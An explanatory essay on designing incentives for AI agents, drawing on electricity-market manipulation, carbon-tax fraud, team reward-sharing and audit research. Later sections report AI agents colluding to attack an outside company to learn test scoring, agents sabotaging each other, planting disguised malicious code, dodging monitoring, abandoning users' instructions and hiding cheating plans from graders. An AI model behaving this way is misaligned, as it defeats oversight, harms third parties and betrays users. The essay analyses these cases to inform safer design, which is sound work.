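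The right interval depends on how long the work can wait. A minute's delay matters little for an hour-long job but is too long for an agent that needs an answer within a second. *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) describes the same trade-off for computer networks, where immediate decisions favour bidders close to the server and batching bids makes everyone wait.

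### Household devices that bid for electricity

A trial on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State showed that automated bidders can share a limited resource without a damaging race. For a year, devices in just over a hundred homes bid for electricity in an auction that ran around the clock. The local power line had a hard limit, which varied between 500 and 1,500 kilowatts during the project.

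Markets of this kind set a new price every few minutes. Suppose the line can carry 500 kilowatts, but devices would draw 600 at the current price. The price rises until devices with lower bids have cut their use by 100 kilowatts. A household that dislikes a cooler room can have its thermostat bid more, without having to tell the electricity company how strongly it feels.

The economist Lynne Kiesling reports in Knowledge Problem that the market kept demand within the limit. Households that paid the changing price saved 27% on their bills and cut their peak demand by 15 to 17%. Kiesling helps to develop such markets, so she is not a neutral judge, but the trial used real homes and a real power line.

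A thermostat gained nothing by bidding a second earlier, because the market processed all the bids together. The devices used set formulas to turn a household's preferences into bids, so they didn't search for ways to beat the auction. AI agents might, and in a market of about a hundred homes, a group of them could lower the price by holding back demand together. A designer could keep the benefit of fixed formulas by letting an AI agent choose its owner's settings while a formula does the bidding. The agent could still enter false settings, but it could respond to rivals' bids from one auction to the next only if it could keep changing those settings.

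## Exploits that run between two sets of rules

The Olympic Peninsula trial had one market and one power line. California's wholesale electricity system had several markets with different rules, and traders made money from the differences. In the crisis of 2000 and 2001, prices soared, the state had rolling blackouts and one of its largest utilities went bankrupt.

### A price cap with an exit

Two organisations ran California's main electricity markets. The Power Exchange held a daily auction for the next day's electricity, which handled about 85% of sales. The grid operator, California ISO, ran a smaller auction for last-minute electricity, managed congestion on the power lines and bought reserve capacity. It capped the last-minute price at $750 per megawatt-hour in June 2000 and $250 from August. The cap also held down prices in the Power Exchange, because buyers could wait for the later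 auction.

California's price cap did not apply in neighbouring states. Rampton reported for PR Watch that Enron, an energy-trading company, noted in an internal memo that traders could buy power in California at $250 per megawatt-hour and sell it elsewhere for $1,200. The profit on 100 megawatt-hours would be $95,000.

The cap also had an exception inside California. When the grid operator ran short, it bought imports outside its auction and sometimes paid more than the cap. A seller could therefore send electricity out of the state, often only on paper, and sell it back as an import. If the grid operator paid $400 a megawatt-hour, the seller got $15,000 more for 100 megawatt-hours than at the cap, minus any fee to a partner across the border. Enron's traders called this "Ricochet".

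California ISO's *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002) suggests that neither trick paid well for most of 2000. Prices in neighbouring states rarely exceeded California's, and they fell whenever California lowered its cap. But in early December, most last-minute electricity came from imports priced above the cap, and the report found strong evidence that suppliers were using the import exception to get around the cap.

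On December 8 a looser cap replaced the fixed one. Sellers could now charge more if they reported their costs and accepted that they might owe refunds. The grid operator could trace a sale inside California to a particular power plant, but not an import, so exporting electricity and re-importing it hid its true cost. Sellers could also export electricity and sell it to a state agency that had begun buying power, and federal regulators later exempted those sales from refunds.

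### Paid to relieve congestion

Suppose a power line can carry 1,000 megawatts and traders schedule 1,100 southward. A trader who schedules 100 northward brings the net flow down to 1,000, so the grid operator paid for such schedules and charged the traders who scheduled power south. At $50 a megawatt-hour, the trader who scheduled power north would earn $5,000 an hour.

In the scheme that Enron called "Death Star", a trader scheduled power through California in the direction that earned a payment from the grid operator, California ISO, then back to its starting point on lines that California ISO did not manage. California ISO paid for the schedule whether or not any electricity flowed, and the loop included no power plant or customer. According to a memo read out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Enron* (2004), Enron got paid "without actually moving any energy or relieving any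 congestion".

A trader could also create the congestion. In a scheme called "Load Shift", Enron overstated its customers' demand in one region, which made a line look overbooked, and then was paid to correct the schedule. It also owned 62% of the rights that paid out when the main line from north to south was congested.

Traders also earned money on lines that were out of service. The scheduling software accepted schedules on these lines and paid some traders to offset others, so that the net flow was zero. The grid operator then cancelled all the schedules but didn't take back the payments, which came to $3.35 million for one five-hour outage in May 2000. In 1999, the operator had proposed rejecting such schedules, but the Power Exchange objected because the change would conflict with its own software.

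California ISO's *Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2003) estimates what several schemes earned between 1998 and mid-2002:

| Scheme | Enron's gain | All traders' gain, including Enron |
|---|---|---|
| Selling reserve capacity a day ahead and buying it back more cheaply | $5.1 million | $59.6 million |
| Circular schedules such as "Death Star" | $5.3 million | $21.5 million |
| Schedules on dead lines | $0.3 million | $6.6 million |
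| Other schedules cancelled after earning a congestion payment | $0.1 million | $2.8 million |
| Overstated demand on the main north–south line | $1.4 million to $3.2 million | Not estimated |

The first four add up to about $90 million. That total probably includes some innocent schedules, because the records often don't show why a trader cancelled one or whether a loop had a real customer. But the table leaves out "Ricochet", for which the grid operator gave no dollar figure.

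### Withholding cost far more

A large seller could profit by withholding power, without combining any rules. Suppose a firm can produce 1,000 megawatt-hours at a cost of $50 each. If it offers all of them, the price is $100 and it makes a profit of $50,000. If it holds back 200 and the price rises to $200, it makes 800 × $150 = $120,000. Unlike the threats in Britain's electricity auctions, withholding doesn't depend on what rivals expect. It worked especially well in California because most customers paid fixed retail prices and had no reason to use less.

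Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, estimated competitive prices from the costs of individual power plants. Spending on wholesale electricity rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. They attributed 59% of the increase, or about $4.1 billion, to sellers' power over prices, 21% to higher production costs, and 20% to the larger profits that lower-cost plants would have earned even in a competitive market.

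Their method counts any inefficiency as market power, including honest mistakes. But prices had stayed close to competitive levels for long periods, so a constant flaw in the market can't explain the result. The researchers also had ties to the market, since Borenstein sat on the Power Exchange's board and the other two served on committees that monitored it or the grid operator.

Market power cost about $4 billion in five months, while the trading schemes in the table earned about $90 million in about four years. Wolak, Barber and colleagues (2002), in *Opinion on Oversight and Investigation Review*, concluded that the schemes were not the root cause of the crisis. The $4 billion probably includes some of the profit from the "Ricochet" scheme, because re-importing helped sellers charge scarcity prices despite the cap.

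Enron also had a larger opportunity outside the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees American wholesale electricity markets, found that Enron manipulated thinly traded physical markets to profit in financial ones. Suppose a trader loses $10,000 by overpaying for gas, which raises the published price by 50 cents per unit. If the trader also holds contracts on a million units whose payouts rise with that price, it gains $500,000 on them. FERC's *Findings at a Glance* (2003) puts the profits of Enron's online trading platform at more than $500 million in 2000 and 2001, but doesn't give the share that came from manipulation.

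### JPMorgan's make-up payments

Grid operators often promise to make up the difference if they tell a power plant to run and the market price doesn't cover its bid. Without this promise, owners might not offer plants that are slow or expensive to start. JPMorgan's energy-trading company controlled two old gas units in California that were usually too expensive to run. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) explains how it made them profitable:

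1. A plant has a minimum level at which it can run, and its owner could ask for up to twice the estimated cost of that output. JPMorgan asked for about $90 per megawatt-hour for the first 91, when the market price was $30 to $35.
2. For any output above the minimum, it offered to pay the grid operator $30 per megawatt-hour. If that covered another 130 megawatt-hours, the average price would be only about $19, so the plant looked cheap and the software chose it.
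3. JPMorgan then bought back the extra output in the last-minute market, and the plant ran at its minimum.
4. The grid operator paid the full $90 for the minimum output. Because of a flaw in the formula, JPMorgan also kept its market revenue.

On September 22, 2010, one unit took in $71,962 from the market and spent $106,567 on gas and other operating costs, a loss of $34,605. It then received a make-up payment of $159,987, which turned the loss into a profit of $125,382.

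JPMorgan used twelve such strategies in California and the Midwest, and began ten of them while FERC was investigating. One exploited the software's practice of planning each day separately. JPMorgan bid very low for the last hours of a day so that its plants would be running at midnight. Because the plants needed time to slow down, JPMorgan could then charge $999 per megawatt-hour for the next two hours, when the market price was about $12.

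In 2013 JPMorgan paid a $285 million penalty and gave up $125 million in alleged unjust profits, for a total of $410 million. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

### Carbon permits and a vanishing tax

In European carbon trading, the second set of rules was the tax code. A business that sells to another business in its own country normally charges value-added tax and passes it on to the government, which refunds the buyer. The seller doesn't charge this tax on sales to businesses in other EU countries.

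Suppose Ana buys permits from abroad for €10,000 and sells them to Ben, in her own country, for €10,000 plus 20% tax. She owes the government the €2,000 in tax but disappears with it. Ben claims his €2,000 refund, so the government pays out money it never received. If Ben sells the permits abroad, an accomplice can bring them back and repeat the fraud. Fifty rounds with the same permits would cost the government €100,000.

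Criminals had done this before with mobile phones, but permits were easier to use because they existed only as electronic records and could change hands in minutes. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in December 2009 that the fraud had cost governments about €5 billion in 18 months and accounted for up to 90% of trading in some countries.

### Why each rule can pass its own check

Let *a*₁ be what a participant does in one market and *a*₂ what it does in another. Its total payoff is

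*u*₁(*a*₁, *a*₂) + *u*₂(*a*₁, *a*₂)

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are its profits under the two sets of rules. If honest conduct in both markets gives the highest possible *u*₁ and also the highest possible *u*₂, it must give the highest total. Two rules that are sound in this strong sense are therefore sound together.

Designers usually check much less. The designer of one market checks how *a*₁ affects *u*₁, and the designer of the other checks how *a*₂ affects *u*₂, but neither checks how *a*₁ affects *u*₂. JPMorgan's low bid lost $34,605 in the energy market but also triggered the payment of $159,987. A designer who looked only at the energy market would have concluded that nobody would make such a bid.

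Checking every combination becomes impractical as the number of rules grows. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Some exploits also need three sets of rules, as when California's sellers combined the looser cap, the treatment of imports and the refund exemption.

### AI agents on many platforms

Suppose a shop gives a $5 voucher with every $100 order, and a payment service refunds cancelled orders in full. Each policy is reasonable on its own, but a customer who places and cancels a thousand orders keeps $5,000 in vouchers. Few people would bother to look for such combinations. An AI agent could compare the terms of hundreds of platforms with little effort, and if its only objective is to save its owner money, it has no reason to ignore what it finds.

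The best-documented case of AI agents crossing boundaries their designer relied on came from a safety test, not a market. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated with one another and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, not to steal the answers.

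This was reward hacking by a large group. OpenAI had designed the test for agents working separately, but the agents used one another and an outside company's systems. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and their data was missing some of the activity. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also switched off some monitoring and used models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The incident therefore shows that such agents can do this, but not how often they would in normal use.

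Checking each agent separately can also fail when people direct the agents. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group had divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for several Claude agents. Anderson notes that the tasks got past Anthropic's safeguards because the harm was visible only when they were viewed together.

### Making the rules agree

California's export problem needed a regional solution, because a cap in one state gave sellers a reason to sell in another. In June 2001 FERC imposed price caps on sellers throughout the western United States and required them to offer their available power, according to FERC's *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003). Prices fell that summer, but gas also became cheaper and the state signed long-term contracts, so the order doesn't explain the whole drop.

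The order did little about congestion payments. By California ISO's first estimate, schedules that may have been circular earned $4.7 million in 2000, $4.6 million in 2001 and $3.5 million in only part of 2002. A better fix was to pay traders for what they delivered. California ISO proposed taking back congestion payments when the final flows did not match the schedule. The shop in the example could likewise wait to issue its voucher until the customer can no longer cancel.

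Aligning rules can also allow useful trading without false reports. California's utilities often understated their customers' demand, which left the grid operator short at the last minute. In 2000, Enron overstated its demand by 500 to 1,000 megawatts so that it could deliver extra electricity and sell it at the last-minute price. Although Enron's schedules were false, the extra electricity helped fill the gap. Wolak and colleagues recommended letting traders bet openly on the difference between the advance and last-minute prices. The grid operator would then know which schedules represented real electricity, and the betting would tend to bring the prices together.

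Governments could remedy the tax fraud simply by exempting permits from the tax or making the buyer responsible for paying it, so that the seller never held the money. Europol reported that trading fell by up to 90% in countries that changed their rules, which is strong evidence that the remedy worked there. But each country had to change its own rules, and Europol warned that the criminals might move on to gas and electricity.

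### Banning manipulation in general

A ban on one trick often leaves a similar one available. In July 2000 California's grid operator banned traders from cancelling one kind of export after collecting a congestion payment. The traders stopped, but they could still do much the same with other kinds of schedule. JPMorgan's bids later led grid operators to request five rule changes in two years, four of them as emergencies.

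After the Enron scandal, Congress gave FERC the power to prohibit manipulation in general. FERC reasoned that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive". JD Supra's *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices* points out that JPMorgan's bids appeared to follow the market's own rules, so a regulator limited to enforcing those rules might have had no case.

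Intent is hard to prove. JPMorgan's staff told the market monitor that they wanted the grid operator to choose their plants. They did not mention make-up payments, but an internal presentation included praise for a strategy to capture them. An AI agent's written reasoning might provide similar evidence if it is accurate. Wolak and colleagues warned that a vague ban could also discourage useful trades. They preferred automatic penalties for breaches that are easy to verify, such as failing to deliver.

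A marketplace operator can look for manipulation by AI agents without knowing their intentions. It can subtract side payments from each agent's profit and look for agents that keep making trades that lose money without them. JPMorgan's two units lost $7.6 million at market prices over about seven months, while make-up payments brought in $34.6 million. Honest plant operators sometimes need such payments too, so the marketplace operator should look for a pattern of losses rather than punish a single one.

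### Limiting what agents can reach

One repair is to limit the number of platforms an agent can access. An agent with access to only one platform can't combine two, and reducing its access from ten to five cuts the number of pairs from 45 to 10. This is the only one of the three repairs that doesn't require anyone to identify the exploit first, but it makes the agent less useful, since it can't find its owner the best price if it can't compare shops.

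Access limits also have to work in practice. OpenAI believed its agents were isolated, so a designer should test isolation rather than assume it. Limiting each agent separately is not enough, because an owner can put one agent in each of two markets and coordinate them. When the rules of different markets interact, the operators need to see all of each owner's positions.

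## Dividing reward among agents that work together

An owner who puts several AI agents on one job has to decide whether to reward each agent for its own output, for the group's result, or for the difference it made to that result. These rewards can push the same agent in opposite directions.

### Three rewards for a bug hunt

Suppose three agents look for bugs in a program. The first finds bugs *a* and *b*, the second finds *b* and *c*, and the third finds only *c*, so the group has found three different bugs. An agent's marginal-contribution reward is the group's result minus the result the group would have had without that agent. Without the first agent, the group would have missed *a*, so that agent earns 1. The other two earn nothing, because another agent also found each of their bugs.

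| Reward | First agent | Second agent | Third agent | Second agent, if it had found only a new bug *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own output | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Group's result | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the second agent had found *d* instead of *b* and *c*, the group would have had four bugs. But an agent rewarded for its own output would get a smaller reward for doing this, so that scheme encourages agents to collect easy bugs that the others will find anyway. The group reward encourages agents to search for *d* and share useful tools, but it gives the third agent 3 even if that agent does nothing. The marginal-contribution reward gives the third agent nothing for repeating the others' work and 1 for finding a new bug.

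Marginal contribution also has a weakness when two agents find the same bug. The second and third agents both earn 0 for *c*, because the group would still find it if only one of them stopped looking. If one does stop, *c* becomes worth 1 to the other, which then has a reason to continue. But two copies of the same model might stop at the same moment, and the group would then lose *c*.

A designer could also reward only the first report of each bug. If the agents reported in order, they would earn 2, 1 and 0, which adds up to 3, one for each bug, but agents would again compete to report first.

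Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities and share a forum. A separate agent accepted only findings that were valid and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities while generating 27 million tokens (small pieces of text). Agents that worked alone on assigned code found 21 while generating 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's finds were outside that assigned code, and within it the two methods were about equally efficient.

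Each agent's marginal contribution is hard to measure because the agents in the group built tools and specialised in particular kinds of bug. If one agent's tool helped the others find ten bugs, subtracting only that agent's own reports would give it no credit for those ten. To count that help, the designer would have to repeat the hunt without each agent in turn, which would take about 1.2 billion tokens.

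### Why partners work too little

Human teams have another problem, because their pay usually has to come out of what they earn. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied groups in which people can observe only the joint output, not each member's effort. He showed that a team that shares out exactly what it produces can't motivate everyone to give full effort.

Suppose three partners split their revenue equally, and one more hour of work from any of them brings in £30. The hour is worth working if the partner would do it for less than £30. But the partner receives only £10 of the £30, so they stop once they would need more than £10 to work another hour. Unequal shares don't solve this, because each partner would have to receive the full £30, or £90 in total, from an hour that brings in £30.

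*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes on the proof, shows that a more complicated formula doesn't help either. At the best level of effort, the last hour costs each partner about £30. If revenue falls £30 short, nobody knows who slacked. To deter everyone, the formula has to take about £30 from each partner, but it can take only the missing £30 in total.

The team can get full effort if it is willing to give some of its revenue to an outsider. Suppose full effort costs each of three partners £100 and brings in £600 altogether. A contract pays each partner £150 if revenue reaches £600 and nothing if it falls short. The outsider keeps the remaining £150, or all the revenue if the team misses the target. Any partner who slacks loses £150, so working is worthwhile as long as the others work too. Holmstrom argued that this arrangement gives firms with outside owners an advantage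 over partnerships. But the outsider has to be trustworthy, because it would keep £599 instead of £150 if revenue fell to £599, and so could profitably bribe one partner to slack.

This limit matters less when a developer trains AI agents, because the reward is only a number. The developer can credit each of the three agents with the full 30 without having to fund the other 60. Bergemann and colleagues therefore treat rewards to AI agents as free and unlimited.

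The limit applies again when different companies supply the agents and want to be paid in money. Paying each agent its marginal contribution doesn't solve this, because the payments can add up to more than the group's result is worth. If two agents each do half of a job that is worth 10 when finished and nothing otherwise, each has a marginal contribution of 10, so the payments total 20. An owner could then double its income by splitting one agent's job between two accounts.

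### Finding one agent's effect in the group's result

An AI agent has little reason to slack unless its objective includes a penalty for using time or computing power. In training, the bigger problem with a group reward is that agents learn slowly from it. Suppose one of 45 agents discovers a search method that finds one more bug per run. If the other 44 agents' bug counts vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of √44, or about 6.6. This variation makes the extra bug hard to detect, so the agent would need several hundred runs with each method to be reasonably sure which was better.

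David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer worked on this problem from the late 1990s. They wanted rewards that were both "factored", meaning an agent can never raise its reward by a change that lowers the group's result, and "learnable", meaning the reward depends mostly on what the agent itself does. If every agent's reward is the group's result, the reward is perfectly factored but hard to learn from. Rewarding each agent for its own output makes learning easy, but often lets an agent gain from a change that lowers the group's result.

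According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, a reward equal to the group's result minus anything the agent can't affect is always factored, meaning that an action raises the agent's reward only if it also raises the group's result. Subtracting the right quantity also removes much of the noise from the reward. Wolpert and Tumer called their version of marginal contribution the "wonderful life utility", because it compares the world with one in which the agent never existed. Another version subtracts the group's average result over all the actions the agent could have taken. It is easier to learn from but harder to calculate. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments use the same subtraction, so an honest bidder's profit equals its marginal contribution to the total stated value.

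*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* compares rewards for agents that each choose one of seven nights to go out. Suppose that Friday is worth 20 to the group when four agents attend, but crowding reduces this to 18 when a fifth joins. If those present share the value equally, the fifth agent gets 3.6. It would get only 3 by going out alone on Monday, so it chooses Friday. If it were instead rewarded for its marginal contribution, it would get −2 on Friday and 3 on Monday, so it would choose Monday.

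Marginal contribution also takes less information to calculate here than a group reward, which depends on the results of all seven nights. The other six nights cancel out in the subtraction, so the designer only has to know who came on the night the agent attended. In a computer network, as *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out, a group reward would require telling every router at every step how much data the entire network had carried.

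As with carbon credits, the agent must not be able to influence the baseline. Suppose the first agent in the bug hunt disables the second, which then finds nothing. The group still has all three bugs, but without the first agent's reports it would now have only *c*. The sabotage therefore raises the first agent's reward from 1 to 2.

Wolpert and Tumer's definition prevents this by removing from the comparison everything the agent can affect. If the first agent can affect the second, the designer ignores both of their reports when working out the baseline. That leaves only *c*, and the first agent earns 2 whether or not it disables the second. But if every agent can affect every other, the baseline is empty and each agent's reward is again the group's result. Keeping agents from affecting one another therefore prevents sabotage and also lets the designer give each agent a reward it can learn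 from.

### Scoring agents on each other's reports

A designer who can't measure the group's result can't use any of these subtractions. Bergemann and colleagues propose comparing the agents' reports instead.

In the example, two agents review a piece of software before its release. The software is equally likely to be safe or faulty. If it is safe, neither agent sees a fault, and if it is faulty, exactly one of them sees the fault. Both agents want the software released either way.

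An agent that sees a fault knows that the other saw nothing. An agent that sees nothing gives a two-thirds chance that the other saw nothing either. The designer can therefore treat each report as a prediction about the other report, and score it:

| | Other agent reports nothing wrong | Other agent reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Report nothing wrong | 7 | 1 |
| Report a fault | 9 | −9 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that saw nothing expects a reward of 5 from telling the truth (⅔ × 7 + ⅓ × 1) and 3 from lying (⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 9). An agent that saw the fault gets 9 for telling the truth and 7 for lying. The designer orders a release only if both agents report nothing wrong, and adjusts the rewards to cancel whatever they would gain from the release. An unlimited penalty stops them from disobeying. The designer then releases only safe software without checking it.

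Bergemann and colleagues prove that this approach works much more generally if the rewards are large enough. But the designer has to know what each kind of agent believes about the others, and different kinds must have different beliefs. If seeing a fault gave an agent no information about what the other had seen, the scores couldn't separate honest reports from lies.

The proof also covers only an agent that lies on its own. If both agents always report no fault, each earns 7, instead of an average of 6 for honesty, and the designer releases all the faulty software. Either agent could then get 9 by reporting a fault, so the agents need a reason to keep to the deal, such as repeated dealings or a shared objective. The scheme can fail even without a deal. If one agent always reports a fault and the other never does, neither gains by changing only its own reports, and the designer never releases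 anything.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen tested a related method on language models in 2026, using a separate expert model to supply the predictions. According to Bergemann and colleagues, training on answers ranked by such scores recovered most of the accuracy that a model had lost when researchers trained it to deceive. This suggests that the scores can reward truthful answers, but it doesn't show that they would still do so if agents colluded.

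### Tying one agent's reward to another's choice

The second proposal uses agents biased in opposite directions. Suppose two agents each set a budget, and the right amount for both is $500. The agents know this but the designer doesn't. Left alone, the first would set $600 and the second $450. The designer doesn't know these biases either, only that the second agent's bias is always half as large as the first's and in the opposite direction.

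A heavy penalty for disagreement would bring the two budgets together, but at about $525, halfway between what the agents want. The proposal therefore adds a correction that depends on the gap between the budgets. The designer chooses the rewards so that, in equilibrium, the gap is a fixed fraction, such as a tenth, of the difference between the biases. A gap of $15 then means the biases differ by $150, so they must be +$100 and −$50. The rewards change with the gap so that they offset both biases.

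The agents choose at the same time and only once. They settle on $507.50 and $492.50, and a smaller fraction would bring both amounts closer to $500.

This requires the designer to know exactly how the two biases are related, and each agent to know both biases and the right budget. Bergemann and colleagues leave open what to do when the biases are unrelated. Two copies of one model would be a particularly bad choice, since both might set $600, and then there would be no gap to trigger a correction.

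Collusion also removes the correction, because the two agents' corrections cancel out when their rewards are added together, leaving only the penalty for disagreement. Two agents that maximise their combined payoff would therefore choose about $529 and $521.

### A market inside a machine

A designer can avoid calculating each agent's share by letting the agents pay one another. Eric Baum tried this in the 1990s with a system called Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices bring together knowledge no central planner has. Baum's paper *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* describes how prices in the first version became estimates of future reward.

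In Hayek, small computer programs bid for control of a puzzle. The highest bidder pays the previous owner and makes its moves. It then collects any reward from the puzzle, along with the next winner's payment. Suppose one program pays 2 for control and makes a useful move. Another then pays it 5 and finishes the puzzle for a reward of 9. The first gains 3 and the second gains 4. A program that pays 5 but spoils the position, so that the next winner pays only 1, loses 4. Programs that lose too much money disappear, while rich ones create altered copies of themselves.

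*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) reports that the system learned to copy almost any stack of up to 200 coloured blocks, while competing methods managed at most eight. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

They credit three rules: everything has an owner, all trade is voluntary, and whatever one program pays, another receives. Under these rules, if the other programs make only profitable trades, a new program can earn money only by increasing the total reward from the puzzle.

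Earlier systems broke these rules. In John Holland's classifier systems, many programs acted at once and usually shared the reward, so a program could profit by being active when the reward was paid, even if it had made the result worse. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber add in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* that Holland's system could create money from nothing, and that programs in a later system could steal from one another.

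Baum and Durdanovic tested the rules by violating them. When trades could create money, the programs learned to collect it without solving the hard problems. When money drained away too fast, the economy collapsed, leaving more or less random programs. When lower bidders could sometimes win, so that an owner could no longer keep control by outbidding everyone else, the system never solved a problem with more than six blocks.

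But the rules were not enough to make the system reliable. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version of Hayek with some changes, and it typically got stuck after stacks of five blocks. When they gave it five programs known to solve the puzzle, it built stacks of 30. Allowing those programs to produce offspring slowed the system down, probably because new programs always won their first auctions.

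### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Harvard and elsewhere, revives the idea with language models. The agents all use the same model and differ only in their prompts, which state when to act and what to do. They pay one another as in Hayek, and also pay rent. A new agent bids slightly more than its competitors, so that it gets at least one chance, and its bid never changes after that. The system replaces bankrupt agents, often with corrected versions, and creates variations of the richest.

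Qi and colleagues removed parts of this design to see which mattered. These are the results on questions about company finances:

| Version | Average accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No variations of successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| One agent with all the tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |

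A good supply of new agents seems to have mattered much more than the auction. Removing the auction lowered average accuracy by 4.5 points, far less than removing either source of new agents. The full system's results also varied between runs, with the best 12.5 points above the average, so some or all of the auction's apparent benefit could be chance.

In mathematics, *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that a group of agents averaged 43.9% across runs, below the 51.9% for a single agent using the same model. The group's best run improved from 15.9% to 57%. In chip design, the system beat a single agent by about 9% on a combined measure of energy use and delay. The researchers still plan to compare groups with single models that have the same computing budget.

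None of this shows that AI agents respond to pay. The underlying model stayed the same, the agents couldn't change their bids, and the researchers switched off all payments during the final tests. Money only determined which prompts survived and multiplied. This is partly good news for a designer, because the method doesn't depend on the agents wanting money.

Bankruptcy also doesn't eliminate every kind of collusion. Qi and colleagues note that payments between members of a cartel cancel out, so the cartel can survive as long as its members together don't lose money to everyone else. It could even become a monopoly.

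### Three agents with incompatible instructions

All these schemes assume that the designer knows what the group is supposed to achieve. Anthropic tested what happens when the instructions conflict. It put three copies of the same Claude model to work on one Python program on a shared machine and told each copy to rewrite it in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

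The agents quickly assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and planted malicious code made to look like another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its Rust program as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would ignore it.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, which required all three agents to agree. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled. In many truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

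The 98% figure reflects how the conflicts ended and little of the damage done before that. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked out the others, and only later reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concluded that the more capable models were not strictly better at resolving such conflicts.

A truce can also go against what a user wanted. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to keep whichever version ran best, and the losers abandoned their own users' instructions. One Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Like the carbon developers who proposed their own baselines, it had a stake in the measure it was helping to choose.

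If the three users worked for one company that didn't mind which language won, rewarding the agents as a group for a single working program would remove their reason to fight. But if the users want different things, somebody has to decide whose instructions take priority, however the reward is divided. A designer can still limit the damage by letting only one agent at a time change the live program and by preventing agents from controlling each other's accounts.

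## Audits, penalties and the power to change the rules

A designer who can't remove the reason to break a rule can try to punish those who break it. If cheating gains *g*, the chance of detection is *p* and the penalty is *F*, cheating stops paying when

*pF* > *g*

If a violation yields a gain of 100 and has a 5% chance of being detected, deterring it takes a penalty of more than 2,000, including repayment of the gain. JPMorgan's $410 million settlement included $125 million in alleged unjust profits. A penalty of that size would have deterred only a firm that put its chance of paying above 125/410, or about 30%.

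Penalties also can't exceed what a cheater can pay. If a cheater can pay only 500, no fine will deter cheating unless the chance of detection exceeds 20%.

### What a penalty is for an AI agent

An AI agent usually has no money, so a fine falls on its owner or the company that provides it. The fine helps only if whoever pays it can change what the agent does. An owner can rewrite the agent's instructions but usually can't retrain the model, while the provider can retrain the model but may not know what instructions the owner gave. Suspending the agent's account achieves little if a copy can return under another name, so the suspension has to cover the owner too.

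In training, a penalty is a negative reward, and a large one may not deter cheating even when it outweighs the expected gain. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times in each batch and cheats in five of the attempts. Cheating earns 100, honest work earns nothing, and the grader catches 5% of cheats and gives each a penalty of 2,500. Cheating loses on average, but in 77% of batches the grader catches nobody and every cheating attempt scores higher than every honest one. Some common training methods rescale each batch so that its rewards have the same spread, which shrinks the rare penalty to a few times the size of an ordinary reward. Training would then favour cheating overall. Catching more cheats would work better than raising the penalty, although the model may also learn to hide what the grader looks for, as OpenAI's agent did when it stopped writing down its plans to cheat.

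### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Catching more cheats often requires auditors, who have their own incentives. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as the developers of carbon projects did. Auditors could lose their licence for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

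Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around two cities and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, on unannounced visits.
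- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut false reports by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the change didn't come from using more honest auditors.

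Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. Better audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator hadn't been willing to act on them.

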